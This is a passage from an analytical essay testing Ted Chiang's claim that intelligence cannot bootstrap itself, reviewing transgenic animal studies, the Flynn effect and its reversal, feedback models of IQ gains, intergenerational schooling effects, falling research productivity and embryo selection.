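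Other researchers have let altered monkeys grow up. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a virus to give monkeys human copies of MCPH1, a gene that people need to grow a brain of normal size (*Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*). The monkeys did not have larger brains, although the researchers had thought they might. Their brains matured more slowly than those of ordinary monkeys, as human brains do, and the grey matter of the cortex reached its greatest volume about 164 days later.

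Shi and colleagues also showed the monkeys a coloured shape and asked them to pick it out again up to 32 seconds later. The altered monkeys chose correctly more often and reacted faster. The researchers call this test preliminary. Only five of the altered monkeys had survived infancy, so one or two animals with naturally good memories could have raised the average a lot.

*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on four macaques with another human gene, SRGAP2C. Their brains also developed slowly. At three to four years old, they took longer than ordinary monkeys to get food out of small holes, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. They were also less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent barrier, which suggests better planning or self-control. However,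 getting food out of a hole depends heavily on skilful fingers, so doing it better is at best indirect evidence of greater intelligence.

### How far Chiang's claim has to give way

If learning faster and remembering for longer make an animal more intelligent, Chiang's claim is wrong. Extra NR2B and klotho both helped healthy young mice, so we can't dismiss these gains as repairs to damaged or aging brains. Both proteins are also reasonable examples of Chiang's "intelligence knobs".

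A narrower version of the claim still holds. None of these experiments tested altered animals on a wide range of problems to see whether they improved most on those that depend most on a general factor. The mice improved on several tests, but most of the tests required them to remember a place, an object or a shock, so better memory could explain these gains without any improvement in reasoning. On the other hand, if the general factor in mice is mostly how fast they form associations, extra NR2B may have raised it, and mice may have little other general intelligence to raise.

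There is no good evidence of gains beyond a species' normal range. Laboratories often use inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical, so a mouse that outperforms others of its strain may be no better than mice of another strain. Even within a strain, if a treatment raised the average score by one standard deviation, which is a large gain, about 16% of untreated mice would still do better than the typical treated one. The mice with human cells and the monkeys with human genes are the most likely to exceed the normal range, because their brains contain something that no ordinary member of the species has. But so far they have only done better at tasks that ordinary mice and monkeys can also do.

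This partly supports the sceptic's point that scientists can alter mice easily and still haven't produced remarkably clever ones. But most of those scientists were trying to understand memory or treat disease, and they usually changed one gene at a time. Breeders have also tended to select for narrow skills. *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution* lists rats bred for learning to get food or avoid something unpleasant, and its own mice were bred for success at one kind of problem. If intelligence in mice depends on thousands of genetic variants, as it does in people, a fairer test would be to breed mice for many generations, selecting for their combined score on a wide range of problems.

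## Do gains in intelligence feed further gains?

Each treatment, programme or drug that worked raised scores once. The longest record of what happens after a gain comes from whole populations, whose test scores rose for most of the twentieth century without anyone planning it.

### The Flynn effect

Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. He used two methods. In the first, the same people take an old test and a new one. If they average 100 on the new test and 108 on the old, the group used to set the old test's average must have done worse than the group used for the new one. In the second, people born in different years take the same test.

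In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people. Scores on full IQ tests rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or nearly 30 points overall. A person of average ability in 1909 would therefore score only a little above 70 on today's scale. Average test scores have risen by about as much as Chiang's step from 70 to 100.

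But an IQ of 70 is roughly where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and it is absurd to think that nearly half the people of 1909 were disabled. They ran farms, railways and shops. A 30-point gap between two generations evidently doesn't mean the same as a 30-point gap between two people alive now.

The rise was also uneven. Scores on reasoning puzzles, which require little prior knowledge, rose by 0.41 points a year, while scores on vocabulary and general knowledge rose by 0.21. Full-scale scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but only 0.21 during the Second World War. Researchers have proposed many causes, including longer schooling, better food, smaller families, less exposure to lead and more familiarity with tests. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where the economy grew faster, which fits several of these explanations.

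### Did general intelligence rise?

If g had risen, we would expect the largest gains on the tests that depend most on g. Pietschnig and Voracek found roughly the opposite, but this result depends on their classing knowledge tests as the most closely related to g and reasoning puzzles as the least.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, tested the idea on one group in more detail, using the records of 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took the Wechsler children's test at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. Full-scale scores rose by about 3 points per decade of birth. The researchers compared the gain on each of 11 subtests with what a rise in g alone would produce, and eight didn't match. For example, children gained more than expected at putting pictures in order to tell a story and less than expected in vocabulary.

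Some psychologists call such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues disagree, because g is a statistical summary of test scores and other theories of intelligence fit the data as well. They add that the harm from iodine deficiency doesn't follow g closely either, yet nobody considers it unimportant. The economist William Dickens argues from a theoretical model that we have no reason to expect meaningful gains over time to be largest on the tests most closely related to g (*What is g?*, 2016).

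This is a good defence of the gains' value, but for recursive improvement, the skills that rose must help people find new ways to raise intelligence. Flynn thought some of them would help with science. He said that a person in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child says that both are mammals, which earns full marks. Sorting things into abstract categories is useful in research, but people probably learned the habit from school and modern work and didn't need better brains for it.

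### Slowing and reversal

If each generation had used its higher intelligence to raise the next one further, the gains should have grown. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate yearly gains for several short periods, which combine into three periods of roughly a generation each.

IQ points gained per decade:

| Type of test | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.3 (1924–1952) | 4.3 (1952–1985) | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
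| Knowledge | 1.9 (1912–1948) | 3.2 (1948–1987) | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

Gains in knowledge sped up after the Second World War, but by the end of the century both rates had fallen by half or more. This is only a weak test of recursive improvement, since hardly anyone was trying to raise intelligence and the wars disrupted the early figures. Still, it shows that a rise of 20 or 30 points didn't sustain itself.

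Intelligence test scores have fallen in some countries. Norway tests most of its young men for military service, and their average score rose with each birth year until about 1975, then declined. Some researchers blamed genes, suggesting that less able parents were having more children and that better schools and food had hidden the effect for a time.

The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Brothers get their genes from the same parents, and there is no reason for the younger one's to be worse. If genes were causing the decline, it should appear between families but not between brothers. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019), they report that both the rise and the decline appeared in full between brothers, after allowing for birth order and for the growing number of men with no score, who tended to have low-scoring brothers. Less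 able men weren't having more children, either. The causes must be environmental, although the comparison doesn't identify them.

*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) questions whether Norwegians' general intelligence changed at all. The army's test has hardly changed since 1954 and consists of figure puzzles, word meanings and arithmetic. The paper found that the rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from the figure puzzles, and the later fall mainly from word meanings and arithmetic. Old-fashioned words become harder as people stop using them, and people with calculators get less practice at arithmetic. Neither the rise nor the fall seems to reflect a change in the general factor.

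This is compatible with the comparison of brothers, because an outdated word is harder for the younger brother too. But as Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) point out in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, showing that a test is outdated doesn't rule out a real decline in ability.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores of 19,474 German 15-year-olds on a test of completing sequences of shapes. Scores fell by about 5 IQ points in ten years. Most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The researchers checked that no question had become harder relative to the others, but that check would not show whether using a screen had made every question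 slightly harder.

American adults' overall scores also fell over 13 years, most steeply among those aged 18 to 22, according to ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* Older Europeans have done better. In a study of over 128,000 people aged 50 and above in 22 countries, later generations scored higher on some abilities but not all, according to SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*. The broadest summary, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 measured changes up to 2025. Yearly changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability, but many of these trends are hard to interpret because the way the tests work has changed.

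### A loop with a limit

Even if the rise has ended, some of the gains may have fed one another while it lasted. Dickens and Flynn proposed how this could happen in *Heritability estimates versus large environmental effects* (2001), where they tried to solve a puzzle about genes.

Studies of twins often attribute around 75% of the variance in adult IQ to genes. If the other 25% comes from the environment, an environment one standard deviation better than average adds 7.5 points (15 × √0.25). But Dutch conscripts in 1982 scored about 20 points higher on a reasoning test than those in 1952. The average environment would have had to improve by 2.7 standard deviations to produce that gain, making it better than what 99.6% of people had in 1952, and neither schools nor food improved that much in thirty years.

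Dickens and Flynn's solution is that people's environments come to match their abilities. In their basketball example, a boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys the game more, so he plays more, gets into the school team and receives good coaching, which together turn his small natural advantage into a large one. An identical twin raised elsewhere would probably follow a similar path, so a twin study would attribute the whole advantage to genes, even though practice and coaching produced most of it.

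The same loop can enlarge an outside improvement, such as a more demanding job. Suppose the job adds 1 IQ point, and each point a person gains leads to better books, friends and work that add another half a point. The total gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2 points. A second loop may run through other people, since a player improves faster when everyone else on the court is good. Suppose each point gained by the population adds another 0.3 points to every member. If everyone gets the same 1-point improvement, each person ends up gaining 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.3), or 5 points, compared with 2 if only one person gets it. The two loops together could explain how modest causes produce a large rise.

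These numbers are invented, but the limit doesn't depend on them. The two feedback effects add up to 0.8 here, and their sum plays the same part as r, the ratio of each gain to the one before. If the sum were 1 or more, even the smallest improvement would make scores rise without end. Gains from early-childhood programmes fade, which suggests that the real sum is below 1. The model can explain this fading, because the outside push ends with the programme. The loop only amplifies an outside push, so we should expect scores to stop rising when schools and living conditions stop improving.

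Critics objected that if ability and environment had become more closely matched over the century, the spread of IQ scores should have grown. Dickens and Flynn replied that the match had probably not become much closer. Their model works even if the amount of feedback stays constant. The more serious weakness is that nobody has directly measured the strength of the two loops, so the model shows how small causes could have produced the Flynn effect but not that they did.

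### From ability to mathematics and back

Schools are a good place to look for such feedback. A child who reasons well should learn more mathematics, and learning mathematics might improve her reasoning. In *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025) followed German pupils through the first four years of primary school and tested their cognitive ability and mathematics every year. They asked whether a child's ability one year predicted her mathematics the next, beyond what her earlier mathematics predicted, and whether the reverse was true.

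Ability predicted later mathematics fairly well. Mathematics had only a small effect on later ability, with every estimate below 0.2, although the effect grew slightly as the children got older. A feedback loop depends on both effects, so a child who gains ability keeps most of that gain, but the loop adds little to it. If an extra unit of ability adds about 0.2 units of mathematics, and an extra unit of mathematics adds at most 0.2 units of ability, then a one-unit gain in ability produces a further gain of no more than 0.04 units.

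The study began with 1,726 children, but only 366 had complete results, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. It also only observed the children, so a third factor such as a good teacher could have affected both subjects. Berger and colleagues' trial, in which children's reading and geometry improved a year after memory training, is better evidence that one mental gain can lead to another. Neither study found a gain that led to another of nearly the same size.

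### From parents to children

A gain could also compound if more capable parents raised more capable children. Parents with more schooling have children who score higher, but they also pass on their genes, so economists have looked for parents whose extra schooling was unrelated to their ability.

Carneiro, Meghir and Parey (2013) used differences in the cost of continuing education for American women, depending on where and when they grew up, to estimate how a mother's schooling affects her children. Each extra year raised her child's mathematics score at age seven or eight by almost 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the IQ scale. Dickson, Gregg and Robinson (2016) studied the British school reform of 1972 and found that children whose parents were affected by it scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher in school tests, an advantage visible from age four to 16. In Sweden, Lundborg,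 Nilsson and Rooth (2014) found that mothers' extra schooling improved their sons' scores on the army's test at 18, while fathers' extra schooling made little difference.

These figures allow a rough estimate of r. An extra year of compulsory schooling raised people's own scores by about 2.1 points on average, so a gain of 1.5 points in their children would make r about 0.7. If each generation passed on 70% of its gain to the next, the total gain from that one year, added up across all generations, would level off at about 7 points.

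The true figure is probably a good deal lower. A mathematics test at age seven does not measure the same thing as an adult IQ test, and many early gains fade. Carneiro and colleagues also found that some of the benefit probably came through higher family income, later childbearing and better-educated husbands, none of which requires the mother to have become more intelligent.

The most discouraging evidence comes from Norway, where a reform that lengthened compulsory schooling raised young men's scores on the army's IQ test by 3.7 points for each extra year of school. Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005) found little evidence that parents' extra schooling made their children stay in education longer, except for a small effect of mothers on sons. The fathers' IQ gains therefore do not seem to have led to more schooling for their children.

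### Tools for thinking

Chiang accepts one kind of recursive self-improvement, in the tools people use for thinking. In his view, people are no more intelligent than they were ten thousand years ago, but their tools are much better. Almost any ten-year-old can multiply 47 by 23 on paper, while an educated Roman would have had some trouble multiplying XLVII by XXIII. Chiang wouldn't call the child more intelligent than the Roman, because the child's advantage comes from a better system of numerals.

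These tools help people to invent other tools. Writing lets a mathematician build on the work of somebody who died centuries ago. Good numerals make algebra easier, and algebra helped Newton to invent calculus. Chiang points out that Newton must already have been very intelligent to do that, and that calculus mainly benefited the people who came after him. Civilisation as a whole therefore improves its ability to improve itself, even if no individual does.

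*Until Its Time Comes* largely agrees, but imagines a visitor from a century ago finding that nearly everyone carries a device connected to almost all human knowledge, and asks what that is if not an intelligence explosion. Chiang would call it a technological explosion. The line between intelligence and technology is less clear than it looks, because learning to use some tools raises people's IQ scores. One such tool is classifying dogs and rabbits as mammals, a learned technique much like using Arabic numerals.

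Research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. If tools for thinking made each discovery easier than the last, productivity should have risen. Bloom and his colleagues treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. On average, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep incomes growing at the same pace. They found similar declines in productivity in farming, medicine and computer chips.

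Those researchers already had the new tools. Today's chip designers use far more powerful computers than designers had in 1971, yet productivity has fallen.

Part of the decline may depend on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, so researchers who added the same absolute amount every year would appear less and less productive as the economy grew. But Thorstad's figures for new drugs per billion dollars, which don't depend on percentage growth, fell even faster. Chiang is probably right that civilisation improves its own ability to improve, but for the past century it has kept up the pace of progress mainly by adding researchers.

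### Thirty years a round

Gusev estimates that choosing among ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that is 2 points a decade, slower than the average rate of the Flynn effect.

The next generation could gain roughly another 6 points in the same way, so r would be about 1. But the process would be recursive only if the people selected this way improved the method or invented a better one.

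Improving embryo selection has a limit. If genes account for 80% of the differences in IQ and a perfect polygenic score captured all of that genetic variation, choosing among ten embryos would add about 15 points. So r could be well above 1 for a round or two but couldn't stay there. Progress towards a perfect score also depends heavily on collecting DNA and test results from more volunteers, which greater intelligence can't replace.

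Finding new methods would be even harder if research on intelligence follows the trend that Bloom and colleagues describe. Productivity that halves every 13 years falls to a fifth in 30 years, so each generation would need five times the research effort to make the same progress. A gain of 6 IQ points might supply that effort if breakthroughs came only from extraordinarily clever people, because moving everyone on a bell curve up by 6 points multiplies the number above today's 160 by five. The number above 130 grows only 2.4 times. A second 6-point gain would multiply the number above 160 by about 4.3, less than the fivefold increase needed. If only one family in a hundred selected embryos, the first gain would increase the number above 160 by about 4%, unless the cleverest parents were much keener than others to do so.

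Shortening the rounds might be easier than increasing the gain from each one. Very clever children could begin research earlier, but starting at 24 instead of 30 would shorten each round by only a fifth. A reliable way to turn stem cells into sperm and eggs would shorten them much more, by making repeated selection possible in the laboratory. If people whose parents had selected them for intelligence made that discovery, and would not have made it otherwise, a small gain would have led to a much larger one.

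But a child born in 2026 will not be thirty until 2056, and unenhanced scientists are working on the problem now. If they solve it first, the result may be a large gain in intelligence that does not depend on any earlier enhancement.

### What an observer of a plateau would see

Average IQ can't be used to recognise a plateau, because test publishers keep resetting it to 100. Researchers could give each generation the same questions, but questions become dated, as the Norwegian test shows. Other signs would be more informative.

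Average scores can rise because low scores rise while high ones stay the same. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that Denmark's gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among the lower scorers, as we would expect if better food and schooling were reaching people who had lacked them. Once everyone has them, that source of improvement runs out.

The gains from different methods would also stop adding up. If good schooling and a supplement each add 5 points on their own, but children who get both gain only 6, the two methods are probably approaching the same limit. In research, each new method would take more time and money to find than the last and would add less. For example, scientists might find a method that adds 10 points after a decade of work, then need twenty years and three times the money to find one that adds 4.

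The most direct test would be to compare scientists whose parents had selected them as embryos for intelligence with their unselected siblings who also became scientists. If the selected siblings scored higher on tests but contributed no more to the discovery of new methods, the gains in intelligence would not be feeding further gains. Such discoveries are rare, so the comparison would need thousands of families and several decades.

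A slowdown in score gains can be temporary, so it doesn't prove that the gains have ended. Scores on knowledge tests rose by only 0.04 points a year between 1937 and 1948, then by 0.36 points a year for the next 14 years. Between 1987 and 2011 the rate was 0.04 again.
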